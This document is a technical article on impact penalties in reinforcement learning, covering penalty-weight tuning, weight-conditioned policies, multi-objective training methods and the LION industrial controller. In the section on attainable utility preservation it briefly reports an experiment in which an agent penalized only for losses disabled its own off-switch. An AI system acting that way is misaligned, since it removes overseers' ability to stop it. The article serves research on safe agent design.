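# Policies conditioned on the penalty weight: changing an agent's conservatism after training

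## Impact penalties and the problem of choosing their weight

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an agent's reward to discourage side effects, meaning damage that the agent does while pursuing its goal and that nobody thought to forbid. The penalty weight sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task, and a larger weight makes the agent more cautious. Designers normally fix the weight before training, which also fixes how cautious the trained agent will be. A weight-conditioned policy is a single trained network that takes the weight as an input alongside its observations, so an operator can make the agent more or less cautious without retraining it.

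Nobody appears to have published an agent whose policy is conditioned on the weight of an impact penalty. Most of the evidence on how weight-conditioned policies behave comes from robotics, industrial control and games, where the weight governs other trade-offs.

### The penalized score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number computed by the designers' reward function. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it earns.

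A reward function can leave out things its designers care about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest route. The reward depends only on speed, so the best policy goes straight through the vase. The designers could add a rule about vases, but they would also need rules for lamps, cables, pets and an open-ended list of other things. An impact penalty replaces that list with one general measure of how much the agent disturbs its environment.

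Let R be the task return, the expected total task reward that a policy earns. Let C be its impact, the expected total penalty that it incurs under the chosen measure, before any weighting. With λ as the penalty weight, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

R − λC.

This use of a weighted sum to combine several objectives into one number is called linear scalarization. To illustrate it with invented figures for the vase example, suppose the agent can take the short route through the vase, take a detour on which it only nudges a chair, or stand still.

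| Plan | R | C | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −24 |
| Detour | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 the agent smashes the vase, at 2 it walks around it, and at 8 it never sets out. The best plan changes at λ = 2/3 and λ = 6. Such values are breakpoints, and changing the weight between them does not change the plan.

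The general form goes back at least to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015), which writes it as U = u − μR, where u is the agent's goal, μ is the weight, and R is the penalty, not the return. The paper considers a much more powerful agent than a robot in a hallway, with a goal such as curing cancer or making paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper bound that the agent could nearly reach without much difficulty, because otherwise a large enough gain in u would outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

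### What an impact measure computes

Most impact measures quantify how far the state of the world differs from a baseline state that represents no interference. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which this kind of penalty led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a human could eat it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A stepwise baseline avoids both problems in these tests by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

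Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability as a measure of the difference between the current state and the baseline. It calculates how much harder each possible state is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages the losses. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than moving a chair that the agent can push back.

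Attainable utility preservation generalizes the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In state s, the reward for action a becomes

$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

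Here r(s,a) is the task reward and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's abilities, and the denominator scales that change by the abilities the agent would have had anyway. Summing the fraction over a whole run gives the impact C.

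The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, five randomly generated goals were enough. The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference so that it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, and when Turner and colleagues tested a variant that penalized only losses, the agent did disable the switch.

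### Why the weight is hard to set in advance

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes two ways to choose the weight badly. If the weight is too small, the penalty fails to prevent the damage, and if it is too large, the agent can't have effects that the task requires. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. The right weight has to deter the agent from hitting the vase to save a few seconds, but still let it make the omelette. That weight depends on the value of the task as much as on the severity of the damage.

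The useful range of weights depends on the units used for impact and task reward. If the designers of the vase agent measured impact in units a hundred times smaller, every C in the table would grow a hundredfold and the useful range would fall from 0.67–6 to 0.0067–0.06, even though the agent's options would be the same. Turner and colleagues show that multiplying the task reward by some number leaves the best policy unchanged only if λ is multiplied by the same number.

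Scaling the penalty as their formula does can give an upper limit on λ. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. This limit depends on the size of the reward and on the rule that the episode ends at the goal, and it doesn't show which lower value to choose.

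Researchers therefore choose the weight with a sweep, trying a series of values and comparing the results. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept whichever performed best. They could compare weights this way because each of their toy environments had a hidden performance score that recorded whether the agent had behaved as its designers wanted. An operator who had such a score for the real world would have little need for an impact penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with a different penalty, one meant to make agents robust to worst-case conditions, and reports that its weight is still typically chosen with a sweep.

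Sometimes no value of λ works, because the penalty measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If the reaction with the least waste produces mostly poison, a high weight makes the system shut the plant down, and a lower one lets it run that reaction and release the poison.

### Lowering the weight step by step

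The obvious way to choose the weight λ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, lower it in small steps while observing what the agent does, and stop as soon as the agent becomes useful. In Turner and colleagues' grid-world experiments, side effects appeared only once λ had become small, and they suggest that this procedure seemingly reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not conservative enough.

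Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure four years earlier and did not trust it. Without knowing the right weight, an operator can't know how large each step should be. The operator might spend a million steps in the region where the agent does nothing, and the next step might skip the useful region and land in the dangerous one. They call this a "precipitous jump". Lindner and colleagues give the same warning about any fixed step size.

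The vase example shows how easily an operator can miss the useful range of weights. If the agent has to drag a heavy table aside to take the detour, raising the detour's impact from 1 to 2.9, the detour wins only at weights between about 1.82 and 2.07. An operator who starts at 10 and repeatedly halves the weight skips this range: the agent stays idle at 10, 5 and 2.5, then breaks the vase at 1.25. Dividing by 1.1 each time would have reached the range after seventeen reductions, but the operator would have needed to know in advance how narrow it was. Outside a simulator, the operator would also have to risk breaking a real vase to find out that a weight was too low.

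Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that the range may be empty, with no weight at which a powerful AI both acts and leaves the world roughly as it was. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, they will report it and react to it, and those reactions count as impact. This objection applies to very powerful machines and to measures that count such distant effects, but it matters little for a robot in a hallway.

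Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a benchmark for experiments on a larger scale than the grid worlds, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. The reward ignores the fragile green patterns nearby, but the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained separate agents with attainable utility preservation at four penalty weights on one of the easier pattern-creation tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). As a rule of thumb, one disturbed green pattern adds 4 to the side-effect score.

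| Final weight | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest weight cuts side effects by about half and reduces the agent's reward by only 2 percent. At a weight of 0.5, the agent loses more than half of its reward. These figures don't show what happens between those two weights.

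*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from Weights & Biases, reports a sweep over another SafeLife task that looks much more like the precipice. The agents had to remove patterns and were penalized for side effects. The exact penalty weight hardly mattered when it was small, but performance collapsed above roughly 0.35. Side effects fell toward zero only at still higher weights, so agents trained with weights in between were less useful and no safer. On the harder task of creating patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse overall than a dummy agent that never moved.

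Some of this may be due more to how the agents learned than to which policy was best. According to the appendices of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the penalty weight λ starts near zero and rises to its final value during training, because an agent that is penalized heavily too early has no time to adapt and learns to do nothing. If an agent does nothing at a high weight, that is therefore weak evidence that doing nothing was the best policy at that weight.

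An ordinary agent is trained with one fixed weight, so each reduction in the weight requires another training run. A run takes 8 GPU-hours, according to the same appendices. Because results vary from run to run, the sweep used fifteen runs for every weight, or about 120 GPU-hours for each row of penalized results in the table. The network that estimates the auxiliary goal does not depend on λ and could be reused for every weight, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the training steps. This is a small amount of compute for a small game, but it grows with the size of the agent. It also pushes operators to lower the weight in a few large steps, which the procedure most needs to avoid.

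Making each adjustment to the penalty weight easier would not settle who adjusts it, or how far. By 2021, Turner was pessimistic about this, telling the podcast AXRP, "I expect that knob to get turned too far".

### The weight as an input

A weight-conditioned policy avoids retraining for each new weight. The network takes the state s and the weight λ as inputs and outputs an action. Training covers many values of λ, and the penalized score always uses the same value the network receives. Moving from 2.5 to 2.4 then means changing an input and running the agent again. An operator could lower the weight in seventeen steps or seventeen hundred, and could raise it again after an unwelcome result.

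Making each step easy does not by itself make it safe to lower the weight slowly from a high value. Safety also depends on whether the operator can trust the agent at weights where nobody has observed it, and on what happens at abrupt transitions. If the best policy switches abruptly from standing still to smashing the vase as the weight falls, a network that has learned its task perfectly will do the same. A network that moves smoothly between the two behaviors must follow a suboptimal policy at some weights.

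Whether an operator can trust the agent at a weight nobody has tested depends partly on whether training covered that weight. Suppose training draws weights at random from between 0.1 and 5, and the operator then watches the finished agent at 0.5, 1 and 2. Nobody has seen what the agent does at 1.4 or 7. But training sampled weights around 1.4, and whenever the network did badly there, training adjusted it to score better. Training never corrected the network at 7, so the agent's behavior there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The same problem can arise between sampled weights. For example, if training used only 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, it never sampled 0.3.

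The remedies also differ. At a weight of 1.4, the operator may only need a trial run. At 7, a trial run will show what the agent does, but if the behavior is bad, the operator has to go back to training. Sampling doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because a network can do well on average over the whole range and badly in one narrow band. For the vase agent with the heavy table, the only band worth using runs from 1.82 to 2.07.

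## How one network is trained for every penalty weight

A weight-conditioned agent learns much like an ordinary one. The main differences are that the training program changes the penalty weight from episode to episode and keeps task reward and impact separate until it has to compare actions. Published versions balance other goals, such as treasure against fuel in a game. The method should work for impact penalties with few changes, provided that the penalty doesn't depend on the weight and the agent can observe whatever the penalty is measured against.

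### One round of training

For the vase agent, one round of training goes like this:

1. The training program draws a penalty weight λ at random, say 2, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. At each step the network receives the state s and the weight λ and outputs an action a. A few of the actions are random, so that the agent keeps exploring.
3. The environment returns the next state s′ and two numbers, the task reward r and the impact penalty c. The program stores them separately, without multiplying c by λ.
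4. A critic, which is a network that predicts future rewards, learns to predict the task reward and the impact still to come as two separate numbers.
5. The program combines the two predictions using λ and adjusts the policy toward actions with a higher combined score. Then it draws a new weight.

The critic is called vector-valued because it has two outputs, Q_R(s,a,λ) and Q_C(s,a,λ). Q_R estimates the task reward and Q_C estimates the impact that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network's policy at weight λ. The best action is the one with the highest Q_R − λQ_C.

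Both outputs depend on λ, even though neither is multiplied by it. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the policy changes with the weight, so the future that the critic has to predict changes too. When λ is 0.5, the vase agent will take the short route, so at the start of the hallway the critic should predict a task return of 8 and an impact of 4. When λ is 2, it should predict a task return of 6 and an impact of 1.

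The two outputs also have to describe the same future. Critics trained separately, one for the task alone and one for avoiding impact alone, don't meet this requirement, because each predicts results for an agent that pursues only its own objective. For the first step toward the vase, the task critic predicts 8 and the impact critic predicts 0, since an agent that only avoided impact would stop before it hit anything. For the first step of the detour, they predict 6 and 0. The step toward the vase therefore scores higher at every λ, and the agent walks up to the vase however high the operator sets the weight. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried combining separately trained critics on other trade-offs, and the method performed poorly.

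### The value-based update

Q-learning is a standard method that trains only a critic and always picks the action the critic rates highest. After each step it corrects the prediction for the action just taken, using the reward received plus the prediction for the best next action. With two channels, the program first finds the best next action at the current weight:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \left[ Q_R(s',a',\lambda) - \lambda\, Q_C(s',a',\lambda) \right]$$

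It then computes one target for each channel:

$$y_R = r + \gamma\, Q_R(s',a^*,\lambda), \qquad y_C = c + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a^*,\lambda)$$

Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count less. The program adjusts the network to bring Q_R(s,a,λ) closer to y_R and Q_C(s,a,λ) closer to y_C. Both targets use the same action a*, so the two predictions are about the same future.

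Suppose the agent takes a step that earns no reward and does no harm, and reaches the point where the short route and the detour divide. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the step's targets at λ = 2 are 6 for reward and 1 for harm, which are the detour's values, because the detour scores 4 and the short route 0. At λ = 0.5 the short route scores higher, so the targets for the same step are 8 and 4.

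A critic could instead have a single output that predicts the total of r − λc. Abels and colleagues compared the two designs in Minecart, a game in which a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel. They used the same method to choose training weights for both networks, and measured regret, the gap between the score an agent earned and the best possible score at that weight. When the weights drifted steadily, average regret late in training was 0.149 with separate outputs and 0.273 with one output. Separate outputs also give the operator a forecast of impact, which can't be recovered from the total alone.

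### The same loop with PPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains the policy directly. It makes an action more likely if the results were better than the critic predicted, and it limits how much one update can change the policy. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) adapted PPO to several objectives.

In their version the critic predicts the value of states, so it has outputs V_R(s,λ) and V_C(s,λ). After the agent has run for a while at weight λ, the program adds up the task reward G_R and the impact G_C that followed each action. Subtracting the critic's predictions gives an advantage for each channel, which says how much more reward or impact the action led to than expected. In the notation of the penalized score, the two combine as

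$$A = (G_R - V_R) - \lambda\,(G_C - V_C)$$

and the policy update maximizes the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s,\lambda)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s,\lambda)}$$

The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once a good action has become 1 + ε times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This is ordinary PPO except for the two-channel critic and the extra input λ.

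Terekhov and Gulcehre also divide each channel's advantage by a running estimate of that channel's spread, so that a channel with large numbers doesn't dominate the other. With an impact penalty, the agent then trains as though its penalty weight were λσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are the spreads for R and C. Both spreads change during training, so an operator who sets λ to 2 does not get an agent trained on R − 2C. Designers who want λ to keep its meaning could rescale the channels once, before training, and state λ in the new units.

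The agent must also keep exploring. PPO commonly rewards a policy for staying somewhat random, and on Minecart all twelve configurations that Terekhov and Gulcehre tried collapsed when this reward was too small. To prevent this, they steer the policy's randomness toward a target that decreases during training. The target applies to the average over all sampled weights, so the policy could still be far less random at one weight than at another.

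Ambadkar and colleagues clip each channel separately and then combine the channels with the weights, instead of combining them first. In their robot benchmarks, the updates for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps, and combining the advantages first lost 60 to 65 percent of their total size. A weighted score requires some of that loss. At λ = 2, an action that gains 4 in task reward and adds 2 in impact has no net benefit, so its advantages should cancel. Both orders give the same update while ρ stays within its limits. Above the upper limit, with separate clipping, the task channel stops making that action more likely but the impact channel continues to make it less likely.

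Their method found broader sets of trade-offs on the benchmarks than earlier methods did. It includes a term that pushes the policy to act differently at different weights, in proportion to the distance between the weights. The vase agent's best plan is the same at every λ from 2/3 to 6, so this term would penalize the network for correctly choosing the same plan across that range.

### From stored policies to one network

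The idea of preparing an agent for any weight is older than deep learning. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a small number of policies may cover the infinitely many weights well. Their program stored each learned policy along with that policy's expected return on each objective. When the weight changed, the program took the stored policy that scored best at the new weight and trained it further. For the vase agent, three stored policies would be enough, and choosing among them would take one multiplication and one subtraction per policy. The method used lookup tables, so it suited only small problems, such as a network-routing task.

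Abels and colleagues replaced the stored policies with a single network that takes images and the weights as input. The weights changed while their agent was learning. If the weights stay the same for long, the network specializes in them and loses what it learned for others. They therefore updated the network on each stored step twice, once for the current weights and once for weights drawn at random from earlier ones. In Minecart, with new weights every 50,000 steps, average regret was 0.347 when the network trained only on the current weights and 0.253 when it trained on both. It fell to 0.180 when they also kept a varied collection of old episodes for training. An ordinary network without the weight input had a regret of 0.324, so adding the input helped only when the training procedure also changed.

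In this scheme, what the network learns at one weight reaches another only through its shared parameters. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, added a direct route, which they call the envelope update. When the program looks for the best next action at weight λ, it also considers the predictions the network makes at other weights λ′, and scores them all with λ:

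$$(a^*,\lambda^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\lambda'} \left[ Q_R(s',a',\lambda') - \lambda\, Q_C(s',a',\lambda') \right]$$

The targets then use Q_R(s′,a*,λ*) and Q_C(s′,a*,λ*). Suppose the network has learned the detour at λ = 2 but still predicts standing still at λ = 3. The ordinary update at λ = 3 uses only the predictions for that weight, so the network has to learn the detour again. The envelope update can also use the predictions for λ = 2, which give the detour a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. It scores them at λ = 3 as 6 − 3 × 1 = 3 and uses them in the targets. In practice, the program searches a random batch of weights because it can't search all of them.

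Yang and colleagues proved that the update converges to the best achievable score at every weight if it is carried out exactly, but a neural network only approximates it. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, their agent averaged 321 points over randomly drawn weights, against 163 for the method of Abels and colleagues, although results varied widely between runs. The two methods scored almost the same in a simple treasure-hunting game. The update takes the highest score it can find across many weights, so if the network underestimates a plan's impact at one weight, the error can spread to the others.

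Because the best outcomes form a set of separate points, the network is hard to train toward them directly. Yang and colleagues therefore begin by fitting each output to its own target and gradually shift to fitting only the weighted total, Q_R − λQ_C. By the end, Q_R and Q_C can both be wrong as long as the total is right, so the impact forecast, Q_C, may be unreliable on its own.

### Replaying experience under other weights

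All of these Q-learning methods depend on reusing stored experience. When the vase agent knocks over the vase, the program records the state, the action, the task reward r, the impact c and the next state. The penalty weight λ influences which action the agent takes, but it doesn't affect the reward, impact or next state that result from that action. The program can therefore take a step recorded at λ = 0.5 and compute new targets for it as if λ had been 8. It needs to store r and c separately because it could not recover them from the combined score r − λc alone.

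Researchers call this hindsight relabeling, after hindsight experience replay, a technique that uses failed attempts at one goal to train the agent on another. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey of the field, also compares the double update of Abels and colleagues to hindsight experience replay. PPO can't reuse data this way because it needs fresh runs at a given weight to estimate how well the current policy does at that weight.

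Relabeling depends on what the stored episodes contain. Abels and colleagues point out that episodes collected under the best policy for one weight can mislead training for another. If every stored episode comes from an agent standing still at λ = 10, the agent can't learn about the detour by relabeling those episodes with λ = 2. Data from low weights is more useful to a cautious agent, because an agent that crosses the room finds out what is there. Agents can also learn to do nothing when a heavy penalty comes too early, as in SafeLife. A weight-conditioned agent might avoid this by learning about useful actions from its own low-weight episodes, but nobody appears to have tested this with an impact penalty.

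*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022), designed partly for robots with continuous movements, makes relabeling systematic by storing each step several times, each time with a different random weight vector. It also divides the range of weights among parallel workers so that every part of the range supplies data. Otherwise, weights that lead to long episodes would fill the memory. For example, a robot that saves energy moves slowly and rarely falls, so its episodes last longer and produce more steps. An idle vase agent would cause the same imbalance, because it can stand still until the episode's time runs out.

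Researchers compare methods by how well their policies approximate the Pareto front, the set of outcomes (R, C) where the agent can't improve R or C without worsening the other. Hypervolume measures how much of the outcome space a set of policies covers, and a larger value means a better approximation. On a simulated walking robot, PD-MORL's single network of about 340,000 parameters reached a hypervolume 12 percent larger than that of a rival method, which stored 263 networks with 2.8 million parameters in total.

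PD-MORL's rule for choosing the next action in its training targets would be unsuitable for an impact penalty. The rule favors actions whose predicted returns are in roughly the same proportion as the weights. Basaklar and colleagues added it because objectives on different scales can distort training. In their example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and one action has predicted returns of 0.9 and 1 while another has 0.1 and 10. The second has the higher weighted score, 1.09 against 0.91, but the rule picks the first. An operator who sets a penalty weight is specifying how much task reward a unit of impact is worth, and this rule can override that choice.

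In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) added relabeling to an existing algorithm that had used each step only at its original weight. They present the idea as new, although Yang and colleagues and PD-MORL had already used it. They kept the network and the loss the same, so their experiment isolates the effect of relabeling. On a simulated humanoid, the average score across weights rose from 323 to 1,613 with the same amount of experience. Hypervolume rose on five of six robots and fell on the sixth.

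Some of the new weights are close to the original one. Others are based on the episode's returns, so an episode with a high return on some objective gets a high weight on it. This second method would work badly for an impact penalty, because it maps negative totals to values near zero and impact enters the score as a negative number. The detour, with totals of 6 and −1, would get a λ of about 0.05 or less, and the short route would get an even smaller one. Both values are far below 2/3, where the detour starts to be worthwhile. Relabeling would therefore concentrate training on the least cautious weights unless the designers shifted the impact channel first.

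### Collecting data under one weight

In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train an agent that always acts under one nominal reward, the one its designers mainly want, and learns about all the others by relabeling the same data. The reward's components are stored separately, and each training batch uses the nominal reward for half of its steps and altered versions for the other half. In the version closest to a penalty weight, each component's coefficient is multiplied by a random factor between 1/4 and 4, and the network receives the factors as input. The critic has a single output, unlike the vector critics above, so a separate output for each channel is helpful but not essential.

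Changing only the network's input altered how fast a simulated cheetah ran, how high a hopping robot stood and how much effort a humanoid used. The results were comparable to those of an agent that had collected data under every reward. The humanoid's effort penalty is the closest of the three to an impact penalty, because it reduces the reward based on the agent's own actions. Training on altered rewards also improved performance under the nominal reward.

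For an impact penalty, this method would let designers collect all their data at a cautious weight, so few vases would break if they collected it in the real world. But Nauman and colleagues warn that the agent may struggle to learn behavior that its nominal policy rarely produces. An agent that has always kept away from the vase has little evidence about what lies beyond it, so its behavior at low weights would be largely guesswork, even though training sampled those weights. If the nominal weight is so high that the agent stands still, it will learn almost nothing from the data about how to act at any other weight. Collecting data at a low weight avoids both problems, but the agent then routinely breaks vases during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

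### Feeding the weight into the network

The simplest way to give a network the penalty weight λ is concatenation, which adds λ to the numbers that describe the state. Nauman and colleagues use it when the reward can vary continuously. When there is only a fixed set of rewards, they let the network learn a separate code for each one. The network then has no code for a penalty weight outside that set.

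Abels and colleagues note that earlier work on agents with many goals found concatenation prone to instability. Terekhov and Gulcehre compared three alternatives, though they did not include plain concatenation:

- A multi-body network processes the state once for each objective and blends the results in proportion to the weights, before further layers choose an action.
- A merge network processes the state and the weights separately and multiplies the results together, number by number.
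- A hypernetwork is a small network that takes the weights and outputs the parameters of the main network's final layer, so each setting of the weights gets its own final layer.

They tested the designs on Minecart and on Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm with four targets. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the hypervolume over five runs.

| Design | Minecart | Reacher (tens of millions) |
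|---|---|---|
| Multi-body | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 2.64 ± 0.87 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 2.45 ± 0.91 |
| Merge | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 3.33 ± 0.17 |

The merge network came last on Minecart and first on Reacher, though the order on Reacher is uncertain because the results for the other two varied so much. These results give no reason to prefer one design for an impact penalty, so a designer would have to test several on the actual task.

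In the same work, Terekhov and Gulcehre first gave the policy a separate output for each objective and blended those outputs using the weights. This was not flexible enough, so they had to move the blending to an earlier layer. For the vase agent, one output would favor the short route and the other would favor standing still, and no mixture of the two would produce a detour.

### Which weights training visits

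Most of these papers don't use λ. They give each objective a weight between 0 and 1 and require the weights to add up to 1, an arrangement called the simplex. If w is the weight on impact, the score becomes (1 − w)R − wC. The conversion is

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

and the two scores differ only by a positive factor:

$$(1-w)R - wC = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

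Both forms therefore rank all policies in the same order, so they have the same best policy. The simplex form is more practical because its numbers stay small. At λ = 100, the short route scores 8 − 400 = −392 in the other form, and a few such episodes could dominate training. On the simplex, it scores about −3.9.

The choice of scale also affects how often the network trains on each weight. Terekhov and Gulcehre, like Basaklar and colleagues, draw the weights uniformly from the simplex. When w is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that λ falls below some value x is x/(1 + x), so half of the training episodes have a λ below 1 and only about 1 percent have a λ above 100.

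Whether that division is sensible depends on the units of impact. Drawing λ log-uniformly instead gives each doubling of λ the same share of training. The table compares the two methods for the vase agent.

| Best plan | Range of λ | Share of episodes, w uniform | Share of episodes, λ log-uniform from 0.01 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | below 0.67 | 40% | 46% |
| Detour | 0.67 to 6 | 46% | 24% |
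| Standing still | above 6 | 14% | 31% |

Uniform sampling looks better here only because the useful range happens to lie around 1. If the designers measured impact in units a hundred times smaller, uniform sampling of w would give 5 percent of episodes to the detour and 94 percent to standing still. Log-uniform sampling over the same range as before would still give the detour about 20 percent. Nauman and colleagues use a log-uniform scheme for their random factors, with separate draws above and below 1.

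Neither scheme trains the network much on any narrow range of weights. For the agent that must drag a heavy table aside, the weights at which the detour is best come up in about 3 percent of episodes under uniform sampling of w and 1.4 percent under log-uniform sampling. Terekhov and Gulcehre note that if a network is too limited to represent the best policy at every weight, the sampling distribution affects which solution it learns. In practice, errors at rarely sampled weights count for less in training.

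The ends of the range also cause problems. In the treasure-hunting game, Terekhov and Gulcehre found outliers near the point where fuel had zero weight. The corresponding point for an impact penalty is λ = 0, where the agent has no reason to avoid damage.

### What the impact penalty must satisfy

Fuel use and motor effort are easy to treat as a separate channel, because the simulator outputs them and they mean the same thing at every weight. An impact penalty may mean different things at different weights. The total impact C naturally changes with λ, since a more cautious policy does less damage, but the penalty c for a given action in a given situation must stay the same. Otherwise a penalty recorded at one weight would be wrong at another, and the program could no longer relabel its data.

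Attainable utility preservation, as Turner and colleagues define it, meets this condition because its penalty uses the value the agent could attain for each auxiliary goal by pursuing that goal optimally. These values depend on the environment and not on λ.

In practice a network has to estimate them. If it learns from the agent's own data, the penalty can still depend on λ. An agent that stands still at λ = 8 collects no evidence about what it could do on the far side of the room, so its estimates there are poor. At λ = 0.5 it goes there, and the estimates improve. If each weight has its own estimator, the same broken vase could count as a large impact at one setting and a small one at another. If all weights share one estimator, stored penalties go out of date whenever the estimates change.

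The simplest remedy is to learn the auxiliary values first, freeze them and then train the weight-conditioned policy. However, freezing makes any errors in the auxiliary values permanent, and an agent at a low weight may reach places where they were never accurate. The other remedy is to store the situation and recompute its penalty each time it comes up in training. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for a policy conditioned on the trade-off between task reward and staying close to an existing policy. Their measure of closeness depends on the agent's current policy, which changes with the weight and throughout training, so they recalculate it at every update.

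The other condition is that the network's input must include the starting state, or a summary of it, if the penalty uses that state as its baseline. Suppose the agent is in a room without a vase. The penalty depends on whether there was a vase when the episode began, and the current state doesn't contain that information. A critic that receives only the current state and λ has to predict the same impact in both cases, so its prediction will fall somewhere in between. The policy also can't tell whether there is any damage to undo.

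If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, it changes over time, so the network needs the updated baseline as an extra input at every step. A stepwise baseline that looks only one step ahead is easier to use because the results of acting and of doing nothing both follow from the current state, which the network already receives.

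## Systems whose trade-off is adjusted after training

The working system closest to an adjustable impact penalty comes from industrial control. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) trained a controller with a penalty for departing from how an older controller runs a machine. The new controller takes the weight of this penalty as an input. There are further examples in robotics and language models, but few of them concern caution.

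### LION: starting from a familiar policy

LION learns offline, from a fixed log of past operation, and can't try anything on the real machine before deployment. Offline learning is risky because the agent's predictions are least reliable for actions that the log doesn't contain, so most offline methods keep the agent close to the old policy. As with λ, it is hard to decide in advance how close, because the only sure test is to run the agent, so LION leaves the choice to the operator.

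LION's dial runs in the opposite direction to λ. Its setting, d, goes from 0 to 1 and multiplies the task reward, so a higher d makes the agent less cautious. The equivalent penalty weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-d}{d}$$

At d = 0, λ is infinite and the agent only imitates the old controller. At d = 0.5, λ is 1. At d = 1, λ is 0 and the agent pursues only reward.

Training has three stages:

1. One network learns from the log to imitate the old controller.
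2. Four other networks learn to predict the next state and the reward.
3. The program draws a starting state from the log and a random d. The new policy acts for 100 steps in the world that the four networks predict, and the program adjusts it to raise its score.

The score is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[ d\,e(s_t,a_t) - (1-d)\,p(a_t) \right], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t,d)$$

Here e is the lowest reward that any of the four networks predicts, which guards against a network that is too optimistic. The penalty p is the squared distance between the new policy's action and the action the old controller would have taken. Dividing the bracket by d gives e − λp, the penalized score with p in place of impact. The program also rescales rewards to about the same size as the penalties. An extra term, which applies only at d = 0, keeps the policy close to the logged actions themselves. Without it the policy drifted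 away from them, because the simulated runs reach states that the log doesn't contain.

Swazinna and colleagues draw d from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about three-quarters of the draws within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where λ is above 19 or below 0.053. When they drew d uniformly instead, the policy no longer copied the old controller accurately at d = 0, and behavior at the two extremes became more alike. The settings in between seemed to need fewer samples than the extremes.

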